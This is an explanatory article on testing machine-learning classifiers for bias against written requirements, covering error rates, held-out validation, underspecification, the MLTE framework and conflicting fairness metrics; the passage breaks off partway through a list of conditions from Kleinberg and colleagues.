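# Testing machine-learning systems for bias against explicit requirements before deployment

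## What are a learned model, a held-out test and bias?

Testing a machine-learning system for bias means checking, before anyone relies on it, whether it works worse for some groups of people than for others. Such systems rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag welfare claims or estimate who will commit another crime. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) notes that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. (Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.) An employer can write down in advance what a screener must do, for instance miss qualified women no more often than qualified men, and then test it on a set of applicants. Requirement-based testing means checking a model against statements like this, written beforehand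 and each with a pass mark.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that put each case into a category such as "recommend" or "reject". A learned classifier gets its rules from past cases instead of having developers write them by hand. Developers collect these cases and label each with the answer the model should give. For a job applicant, the label might record whether the person did well once hired. Each case also has features, the measurable properties that go into the program, such as years of experience. Training is the search for a mapping from features to labels, and the model is the mapping it finds. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), defines these standard terms in much the same way.

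Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, makes the search easy to picture. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose training has settled on

z = −3 + 0.5 × (years of experience) + 1 × (holds a certificate).

An applicant with six years' experience and a certificate gets z = 1 and a score of 0.73. Someone with three years and no certificate gets z = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that people who did well get scores nearer 1 and the others get scores nearer 0. A large neural network has billions of weights and combines the features in much more complex ways, but it also produces a score when used as a classifier.

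To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold, and the system then recommends everyone who scores at least that much. The threshold is often 0.5, as in the textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, but *Evaluating a classifier*, a course page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, stresses that it is a choice. An employer with time for five interviews will set it high, while one who dreads losing a good candidate will set it low and read more weak applications as a result.

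### Why some data stay out of training

A model can perform very well on the cases used to train it and still be useless on new ones. For example, a program that only stored each training CV with its label would be right about all of those people but would have no basis for judging a new applicant. Real models have a milder form of this fault, because training picks up accidental patterns in the sample along with patterns that hold more widely. Performance curves drawn from training data therefore tend to be too optimistic, according to lecture slides from Queen's University in Canada (2025).

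Developers hold back some of the labelled cases, train the model on the rest, freeze it, then run it on the held-back cases and count the errors. Zhang and colleagues separate validation data, which developers use to tune the settings of the learning procedure, from test data, which they use to check the model's behaviour. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation result has partly picked the luckiest setting, so that result overstates how well the model performs. Strictly speaking, held-out data are the examples that played no part in training or tuning. Developers use them to estimate how often the finished model errs, at least for people who resemble those in the data.

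### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the held-out data describe 100 job applicants, of whom 20 are qualified. The model recommends 24 applicants, of whom 16 are qualified and 8 are not. It does not recommend the other 76, of whom 4 are qualified and 72 are not.

| | Model recommends | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Not qualified | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
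| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

"Positive" means only that the model's answer is yes. The word comes from disease testing, as DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification*, a chapter in a data-science textbook, explains, and a positive can be very bad news for the person concerned. Five rates come out of the table:

- The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model recommends: 16 of 20, or 80%.
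- The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model misses: 4 of 20, or 20%. These first two rates always add up to 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model wrongly recommends: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of recommended applicants who are in fact qualified: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model recommends: 24 of 100, or 24%.

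People tend to mix up the denominators. The same eight mistaken recommendations are 10% of the unqualified applicants, which is an unqualified applicant's chance of being recommended. They are also 33% of the recommended applicants, which is the employer's chance of wasting an interview on a recommended applicant.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 88% here (16 plus 72, out of 100). A model that rejected everybody would still reach 80%, though it would find no one to hire. DS100 points out that accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a model when one category far outnumbers the other.

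All of these numbers were calculated at a single threshold. Suppose the employer lowers it and the model now recommends 40 people, 19 of them qualified. The true positive rate rises to 95% and the false positive rate to 26% (21 of 80), while precision drops to 48%. EPFL also describes how a lower threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate.

### What "bias" means

Now split the original 100 applicants into 50 women and 50 men, with 10 qualified people in each group.

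| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Qualified and recommended | 7 | 9 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 4 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 22% | 26% |

The overall false negative rate of 20% is an average of two quite different rates. The model misses qualified women three times as often as qualified men. If the gap persisted with new applicants, it would be bias in the sense that matters for this kind of testing, which is systematically worse errors or outcomes for a demographic group. The gap in this table may not be systematic, because it amounts to only two people and chance could easily produce it.

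Researchers often treat "bias" and "unfairness" as the same thing, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers. Statisticians instead use "bias" to mean that an estimate is too high or too low on average. A model that scores every applicant 0.05 too low has statistical bias, but it does not disadvantage one group relative to another. If a model scores the 50 men 0.05 too high and the 50 women 0.05 too low, its average error is zero, but it favours the men.

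In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of bias in a test, which combined the statistical and demographic senses of the word. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes this definition and the studies that followed. Cleary called a test biased for a subgroup if predictions from it, using one formula for everybody, were consistently too high or too low for members of that subgroup. Cleary then compared scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with college grades at three schools and found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades, meaning that their college grades were lower than their scores predicted. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the grades may also be biased, and more so than the test.

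Bias in this sense does not require intent. The classic American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company had shown no link between either requirement and job performance. The lower court had found no intent to discriminate, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, where the employer means to treat people differently. The idea applies easily to software, which has no motives. A model that receives no information about sex can still score applicants lower for career breaks,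 which women take more often.

A measured gap does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Under *Griggs*, an employer may keep a requirement that produces unequal results if it relates to job performance. The disparate-impact doctrine is also being challenged in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. Those guidelines include the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal bodies jointly adopted. Crowell's client alert, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind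 the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The dispute is about legal liability, so developers can measure gaps in error rates whatever the outcome.

### Requirements, tests and oracles

To decide whether a measured gap should fail a model, developers use three terms from software engineering. A requirement states what a program must do. A test runs the program on chosen inputs to check whether it does that. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to determine which output is right.

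For example, a payroll program might be required to pay time and a half for every hour beyond 40. A tester enters 42 hours at $20 an hour. The oracle is a hand calculation, which gives $800 for the first 40 hours plus $60 for the other two, or $860. If the program prints $840, its existing behaviour differs from the required behaviour. Zhang and colleagues define testing as any activity that aims to detect such differences.

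An oracle is much harder to find for a learned model. Anyone can work out the right wage, but nobody can tell from a CV whether a stranger will do well in a job, and an employer who could would hardly need a model. Testers call this the oracle problem. The labels in held-out data solve it only partly, because they record success only for people the employer hired, and how the rejected applicants would have done remains unknown. In 1966 Robert Guion, who worked on employment tests at the same time as Cleary, defined unfair discrimination as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of success, but conceded that a person's chance of success cannot be observed. When the labels are managers' ratings, any prejudice in the ratings also becomes part of the oracle.

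An ordinary oracle typically judges one output at a time. A bias oracle has to compare outputs, as Chen and colleagues explain, because one woman's rejection doesn't show how the model handles similar men. A tester can compare pairs with an invariance test, for example by changing the name on a CV from John to Joan and expecting the same output. This test needs no labels. The tester can also compare rates across whole groups. Suppose the requirement is that the false negative rates for women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points (the tolerance). Although no single rejection is the bug, the model in the table fails because its rates are 30% and 10%.

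The same model would have passed if the requirement had concerned false positive rates, which are equal at 10%. The result therefore depends on which rate the developers specify, and they usually cannot avoid this choice by requiring equality on every measure at once, because the measures can conflict. Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as an imperfection that makes a system deviate from its required fairness conditions. This definition is workable, but it excludes any harm that no requirement covers, so a model can pass every test while causing such harm.

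### Two older practices

Testing models for bias combines software testing, in which testers state in advance what counts as failure, with statistical checks for discrimination in hiring and lending, which compare groups. According to the short history in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025), software testing began as little more than debugging and became a distinct practice between the 1950s and the 1970s. Statistical checks grew rapidly after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to ask whether employment and school tests discriminated in ways the new law forbade. Regulators later turned comparisons between groups into rules of thumb, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race and sex along with their decisions,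 which allows similar comparisons for loans. *Bita* (2025), a paper on an assistant for testers, treats fairness testing as an extension of traditional software testing.

Most research on testing machine-learning systems for bias is recent. Of the publications that Chen and colleagues collected up to 2023, 89% had appeared since 2019. Progress outside universities has been slow. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a large South American software company in 2024 and found that they tested for bias mostly by trial and revision, without a standard method. The interviews were short and covered only one company, so they don't show how the industry as a whole tests for bias. The tools also have problems. *Bita* cites evaluations in which many tools had broken dependencies or thin documentation, and only a small fraction were usable enough for routine testing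 in practice.

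## How does testing against requirements differ from validating on held-out data?

In both held-out validation and requirement-based testing, testers run a finished model on cases it did not see in training and count its mistakes. The two methods differ in how testers choose the cases and in what they can conclude when the model passes.

| | Validating on held-out data | Testing against requirements |
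|---|---|---|
| Where the cases come from | A random share of the data collected for training | Cases chosen or built to fit a written statement |
| The question | How often does the model err on average? | Does the model do what this statement demands? |
| What counts as a pass | An average the developers consider good enough, or one that beats the previous model | The mark written beside each statement, with no averaging across statements |
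| What a pass supports | A similar average on future cases of the same kind | The model meets these statements on cases like the ones tried |

An example from ordinary software shows why the choice of test cases matters. In *Model Quality 2*, a set of lecture slides, Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University has students write tests for a function that takes a date and returns the next one. A tester working from the specification would first check month ends and leap days. A function that ignores leap years fails only on 28 February in a leap year, which is one day in 1,461, so it is 99.9% accurate on random dates. A random sample of 1,000 dates would miss the fault about half the time, whereas a single test of 28 February 2024 would find it.

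Hand-picked cases don't show how often a system fails in ordinary use, though. If a function fails on three of ten awkward dates, that doesn't mean it will fail 30% of the time. Passing is also limited evidence. Testing cannot guarantee the absence of bugs, as Kästner points out in the slides, so a model that passes twenty requirements has met them only on the cases tried. To draw conclusions about untried cases, a tester needs a random sample, which gives a quite precise guarantee.

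### What a held-out score guarantees

A held-out test works much like an opinion poll. Let p be the model's true error rate over the whole population of cases, and let p̂ be its error rate on n cases drawn at random from that population. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the two lie ε or more apart:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

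ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36 / √n

With 10,000 held-out cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000, it is 4.3 points. If a model errs on 5% of 10,000 cases, its developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%. The inequality holds for any true error rate and any model, however complicated. Because it is so general, its margin is conservative. The usual formula for polls would give a margin of about 0.4 points in this example.

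The guarantee covers only one model, fixed before anyone looks at the held-out cases. A developer who compares fifty models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best one needs a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. The cases also have to be independent, because a developer learns less from ten photographs of one patient's mole than from one photograph from each of ten patients.

Held-out validation assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and this condition causes the most trouble in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes held-out validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. A hospital that buys the model usually has different patients and cameras, which the contract does not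 cover. Adding held-out cases doesn't help, because even a million of them would only narrow the margin to 0.14 points around the error rate for the wrong population.

Developers often cannot tell how much their held-out data differs from the data the model will receive in use. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, trace this to the habit of splitting one pool of data into training and test sets. The two sets are bound to resemble each other, but developers either don't know whether they resemble the data in use or simply assume that they do. Kuwajima and colleagues, who worked on automated driving, propose that developers first specify the test data based on the conditions in which the system has to operate, then collect data to match.

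### An average can hide a failing group

Even when the future does resemble the held-out data, the guarantee concerns only the average. Take an invented classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and cancerous, with these results on 10,000 held-out images:

| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| Darker skin | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |
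| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Overall accuracy is 95%, and for future patients with the same mix of skin tones the true figure should be within 1.4 points of that. A developer who wanted at least 90% would be satisfied. Now suppose that the hospital also requires that no group's error rate exceed 10%. The model fails, because it gets 23% of the images of darker skin wrong. Chance is not a plausible excuse. With 1,000 images the margin is 4.3 points, so the true rate for darker skin is very probably above 18%. (With only 50 such images the margin would be 19 points, and the hospital could not tell.)

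The 5% error rate depends on the mix of patients as much as on the model. Nine tenths of the images show lighter skin, so the model's low error rate on those outweighs its high error rate on darker skin. In a clinic where half the patients had darker skin, the same model would err on 13% of cases. If four fifths did, it would err on 19%. These figures can't be calculated from the overall accuracy alone, but anyone who has the error rates for both groups can work them out in advance, provided those rates stay the same in the new clinic.

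Splitting the same held-out data by skin tone was enough to reveal the gap, so the two approaches overlap a good deal. Stratified evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group with enough test cases from each, can be held-out validation with an extra requirement. Likewise, "at least 90% accuracy" is itself a requirement, though it concerns only the average.

Even if the data were there all along, writing the requirement down gives the team a reason to record skin tone, which they need in order to compare results across skin tones. It may also prompt them to collect more images of darker skin before they test. And it sets the limit before the result comes in. Without that limit, a team that first sees the 23% a week before launch has a strong incentive to decide that it is tolerable.

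Held-out data does not reveal a flaw shared by the whole pool it came from. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Held-out images from the same source contain the same ink, so a model that relies on it can score well on every skin tone and then do badly on patients whom no doctor has marked yet. A tester could check for this with an invariance test on pairs of images with and without ink, which no random split would supply. But the tester has to suspect the ink first, which is the main limit of using requirements to find unexpected flaws.

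### Models with equal scores can behave differently

In the ink example, learning the wrong habit improves a model's performance on the training data, so every model trained on that data should pick it up. The main, less intuitive finding of D'Amour and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, is that models trained on the same data with the same code can behave differently in use even when they score equally well on held-out data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores.

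Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from this period can determine only the growth rate, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.3 when β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also when β is 0.4 and D is 10. Models with these two pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first model and 40% in the second. Since both fit the data, the choice between them depends on something arbitrary, such as the values from which the search started.

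Neural networks can have far more such ties because they have so many weights. To look for them, D'Amour and colleagues trained each of several networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies scored about the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out average does not measure. Some tests compared scores between groups, some used data from a different source or of worse quality, and some altered a single input and checked whether the output changed.

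One experiment tested 50 copies of a standard image classifier. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The result for skin type is weaker than it may appear. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and compared their accuracy by type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between copies within some types than it did overall, so an auditor would have judged some copies more biased than others. But scores for small groups also vary by chance. When the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to measure that variation, only type IV, with 798 images, stood out (p = 0.03).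 The p-values for types II, III and V were 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. With four tests, at least one p-value as low as 0.03 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

Researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, which made 100 models. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on held-out text. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which a pronoun might refer to a person identified by occupation, and measured how much the pronoun's gender changed each model's confidence that it did. A model that has learned stereotypes will link "she" to occupations with many women. The correlation between the effect of gender and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. The strength of this correlation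 was almost unrelated to a model's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08).

Simple models can have this problem too. In the same paper, the researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. The models differed only in which of several near-duplicate genetic variants they used. They performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their ranking there correlated only weakly with their ranking on participants outside that group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

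Newer models can also score almost the same on held-out data yet differ widely on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech recogniser to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, with a different random seed each time. The share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the best held-out score did worst.

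Error rates for individual groups also varied between seeds, by 4.68 points for Black speakers in a third data set. The usual 95% interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for chance in which recordings are in the test but not for chance in training. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, the effect shrank but did not vanish. They tested only one family of models, in English. For gaps by age and gender, how strongly the model compresses the audio mattered more than the seed. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

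A passing result on a bias test applies only to the model tested, so a company that retrains its model, even on the same data with the same code, has to test it again. If many models tie on accuracy but differ in bias, developers can use a bias requirement to choose among them and need not give up any accuracy.

### Is measuring accuracy validation or verification?

Software engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it does what its users need. Validation includes checking whether the specification was right. A tester can verify the payroll program described earlier by comparing its output with the hand calculation, but validating it requires finding out whether the company owes its staff time and a half after 40 hours.

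Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) note in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean the frequent checks during training that help tune the model, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its intended users. This difference affects what a high accuracy score proves.

Kästner concluded in the essay "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering" that measuring a model's accuracy is validation rather than verification. Verification requires a specification to compare the program with, and for a learned task there isn't one. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, illustrates this with two functions. The first computes tax deductions, and its documentation refers to the section of the tax code that determines the right answer. The second returns the text spoken in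 an audio file. That description states the function's purpose but gives no rule for deciding which text is correct for a given recording.

The essay goes further and treats the model itself as the specification. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) summarises the idea: the model is a description, learned from data, of how the system should behave, and it can be wrong even if the learning algorithm contains no mistakes. On this view, a program that misreads a lesion has correctly followed a description that fits the world poorly, so the error is not a bug in the ordinary sense. Checking the model against fresh data is then like asking a customer whether a draft list of requirements is what they meant, which explains the essay's title.

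This argument is persuasive for individual predictions, but much less so for groups. Nobody expects a classifier to get every lesion right, so one error doesn't show that it is defective, and whether 95% accuracy is good enough depends on what the hospital does with the answers. But a requirement such as "No group's error rate may exceed 10%" is exact, someone can write it before training begins, and a model can fail it, even though it doesn't specify which lesions are cancerous. The same is true of "ink must not change the answer". These requirements specify only part of the model's behaviour, but testers can verify one part at a time.

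Kästner largely agrees. *Model Quality 2* describes capabilities, such as ignoring gender or coping with typing errors, as "partial specifications", and recommends separate test sets for important subpopulations. Daniel Berry, a requirements engineer whose view Villamizar and colleagues also report, goes further and argues that a specification consists of the measures used to judge a model, the acceptable values for those measures, and the facts about the setting that justify those values.

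Kuwajima and colleagues give an example of such a document for a car's camera system. One table sets the mix of test data at 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Further tables give the required performance in each condition. On fine days the system must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians and they take priority. On rainy nights it must recognise 85% of both. The numbers are only illustrative, but the format would work equally well for skin tones or job applicants.

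The part of Kästner's argument that still holds is that a model can fully meet a badly chosen requirement. A tester can verify that a model stays under 10%, but deciding whether 10% is the right limit, or whether skin tone is the right way to group patients, is validation, which requires asking doctors and patients.

The labels also need scrutiny. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) represent what the model has learned, what the data contain, and what the real situation requires as three overlapping circles. They argue that ordinary evaluation mostly examines the overlap between the first two. They give the example of a hiring model trained on records from a male-dominated field, which learns to favour backgrounds that are more common among men. Splitting the held-out data by sex will not expose this preference if the tester treats past hiring decisions as the right answers,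 because the labels then contain the same preference, just as labels based on prejudiced managers' ratings contain the managers' prejudice. The tester needs either better labels or a requirement that doesn't rely on the existing ones, such as a limit on the difference in selection rates between men and women.

### A framework for writing and checking requirements

Partial specifications are useful only if teams write them, agree on them and keep the evidence. Several frameworks try to organise this work, including MLTE (pronounced "melt"), short for Machine Learning Test and Evaluation. Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, including Kästner, designed it at the US Army and Carnegie Mellon and present it in *MLTEing Models* (2023).

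MLTE in effect combines a conventional accuracy check with requirement-based testing, in two rounds. In the first, the people building the model and the people who will use it agree on an accuracy goal, and the builders revise the model until it meets that goal. Both groups then negotiate the system's other requirements, which can include fairness, robustness and running costs, and the second round tests those.

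A software library supports the second round. The team writes a specification that lists the properties the model must have. Because properties are abstract, developers attach one or more measurements (functions that produce a number) to each. A validator then checks whether each number falls within the acceptable range. Software engineers would call this step verification, despite the validator's name. The library stores the results and combines them with the specification into a report that people outside the development team can read.

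The skin-lesion requirement would fit this scheme. The property would be reliability across skin tones, and the measurement would be the error rate for each group. The validator would accept any rate up to 10%. The report would record a pass for lighter skin at 3% and a failure for darker skin at 23%, regardless of the 95% average.

However, Maffey and colleagues did not try this application of the design. Their sample code specifies how well the model does its task and how much computing its training uses. They had not tested the framework empirically when they published it, so the paper does not show that teams who use MLTE catch more bias than teams who don't. They also acknowledge that gathering the evidence is laborious, which is why they automated parts of it.

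MLTE relies on the negotiators to think of the right properties, so if a team never raises skin tone, its report won't mention it. PerSpecML, a method developed by Villamizar and colleagues, addresses that earlier step by taking a team through 59 concerns about the system's goals, users, infrastructure, model and data. They regard it as a complement to MLTE. They tried it with students, with practitioners and in two projects at a large Brazilian e-commerce company, and report that it brought up requirements the teams would otherwise have overlooked. The field has not settled on a standard procedure. In August 2026, *From Failure to Alignment*, a conference paper that proposes another framework, described a systematic process for working out machine-learning requirements as still missing.

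## How is equal performance written as a requirement that a model can fail?

No test result could contradict the sentence "The model must be fair to women", because two people can look at the same error rates and disagree about whether they are fair. A hiring team that wants to test its model could write this instead:

> For each advertised job, the model's miss rate at a score threshold of 0.5 may be at most 5 percentage points higher for women than for men. The miss rate is the share of people the model misses among those in the test data whose managers rated them satisfactory after a year. The test must show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit.

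A model can fail this version of the requirement, which specifies a measure (the false negative rate), the groups, a tolerance, a decision threshold, a unit of analysis (one job), the confidence the test must reach, and the source of the labels (managers' ratings).

### How each part can change the verdict

The hiring model described earlier passed or failed depending on the measure. The other parts matter just as much.

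A requirement for equal performance has to name intersectional groups, meaning groups defined by two or more traits at once, if testers are to check them. Suppose a model recommends 60% of qualified Black women, 90% of qualified Black men, 90% of qualified white women and 60% of qualified white men, with equally many qualified people in each group. A tester who compares only women with men and Black with white applicants will find a rate of 75% on both sides of each comparison, although the model misses four times as many qualified Black women as qualified Black men.

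With more than two groups, the tester also needs to combine their rates into one number. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest. Splitting people into finer groups can never shrink this gap, and if the groups are small, it will often grow by chance alone.

A tolerance can limit the difference or the ratio between two groups' rates, and the choice can affect whether a model passes. If a lender approves 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which looks fairly good. But the ratio of denial rates is 2, because the lender denies 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. A limit on the difference avoids this problem, since the gap is 10 percentage points for both approvals and denials. However, differences work badly for rare errors. A tolerance of 5 points would pass a model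 that makes a dangerous mistake for 4% of one group and 0.1% of another.

The gap between groups can also change a great deal when the decision threshold moves. In Alsayed's tests of a face-recognition model, the accuracy gap fell from about 17 percentage points to 7 as the threshold rose. The groups were people sorted by the first letter of their names, so these figures illustrate how much a threshold can matter but are not evidence about demographic bias. If a recruiter always interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants, there is no fixed threshold, and the requirement should apply to the top ten.

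Teams most easily forget to specify the unit of analysis in a requirement. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants for a warehouse job and 10% of applicants for an office job, at the same rates for women and men. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the warehouse and 20 to the office. Of 100 women, 20 apply to the warehouse and 80 to the office. Across both jobs the model recommends 50 men and 20 women, an impact ratio of 0.4, although the ratio within each job is 1. Pooling jobs, which New York City's hiring-audit law permits, can also hide gaps that favor men in one job and women in another.

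The last part of the requirement is confidence, which determines whether a model passes when there is too little data to be sure of the gap. The earlier hiring model found 7 of 10 qualified women and 9 of 10 qualified men. It would pass under a rule that fails a model only if the data prove that the gap exceeds 5 points, because chance could easily explain a difference of two people. It would fail if the data had to prove that the gap is within 5 points. The sentence above uses this stricter rule, which gives developers a reason to collect more data.

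Teams still have to decide what to write in each slot. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue mostly by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) have the assessor set the number late in the process. The assessor first determines how much protection the people affected need, then analyses the risks, sets objectives, and only then writes criteria for meeting them. According to the catalogue, the criteria depend heavily on the use, so a program that reads job applications needs different ones from a program that inspects car bodies.

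### Which rates have to match?

Most requirements for equal performance take one of four forms. In the table, "positive" again means that the model recommends the applicant.

| Requirement | What the tester compares | In symbols | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of each group that the model recommends | P(recommended, given group) | No |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | P(recommended, given qualified and group) and P(recommended, given unqualified and group) | Yes |
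| Equal precision | The share of recommended people who are qualified | P(qualified, given recommended and group) | Yes |
| Minimum performance | Each group's rate with a fixed floor, not with other groups | Lowest rate of any group ≥ floor | Usually |

Requiring equal selection rates, often called demographic parity, suits cases where the labels aren't trusted. But a model could choose the best men and a random set of women and still pass.

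Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for each group. A hiring model that selected men by qualification but women at random would fail, because it would miss a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. The same paper offers a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. This version suits hiring quite well if the main worry is that qualified people get overlooked.

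Equal precision means that the person who reads the output can trust a positive result equally for each group. If 80% of recommended men are qualified but only 60% of recommended women are, an employer will learn to discount recommendations of women, which harms the recommended women who are qualified.

A minimum-performance requirement holds every group to the same limit instead of comparing groups. One example is the rule that no group's error rate may exceed 10%, which the skin-lesion classifier failed.

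### Why a model usually can't satisfy them all

A team might want to require all of these, since each sounds reasonable. In the example below, a model has the same true positive rate (80%) and false positive rate (10%) for two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 | 8 |
| All recommended | 45 | 24 |
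| Precision | 40/45, or 89% | 16/24, or 67% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails equal precision by 22 points, and the impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53.

Correcting one of these differences between the groups creates or widens another. To match the selection rates, the model could recommend 45 people from group B. But group B has only 20 qualified people, so at least 25 of the 45 would be unqualified. Precision would fall to at most 44%, and the false positive rate would rise to at least 31%. To match precision instead while still finding 16 qualified people in group B, the model could recommend only two unqualified people there, which would make the false positive rate 2.5%, a quarter of group A's.

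The cause is the base rate, p, the share of a group that is truly qualified. In a group of N people, the model correctly recommends N × p × TPR of them and wrongly recommends N × (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing one by the other gives

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

The true positive rate is 8 times the false positive rate in both groups. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p) gives the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. Since p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, group A gets 8 right recommendations for every wrong one and group B gets only 2. Adjusting the model cannot remove this difference while the error rates stay equal and above zero.

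The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a rearranged form of this equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). It shows that if base rates differ between groups and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. One exception is a model that makes no false positives, which has 100% precision for every group and can also have equal false negative rates. Another is a useless model that never finds a qualified person.

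Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had given medium or high risk scores to 45% of Black defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, against 23% of white ones. The company behind it replied that its scores were about equally precise for both groups (63% and 59%). Both were right. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones were recorded as reoffending, and with those base rates and roughly equal precision, the two kinds of error could not both be equal. (Whether the records were a fair count of who reoffended is another matter, because they depended on whom the police arrested.)

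Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
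- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.
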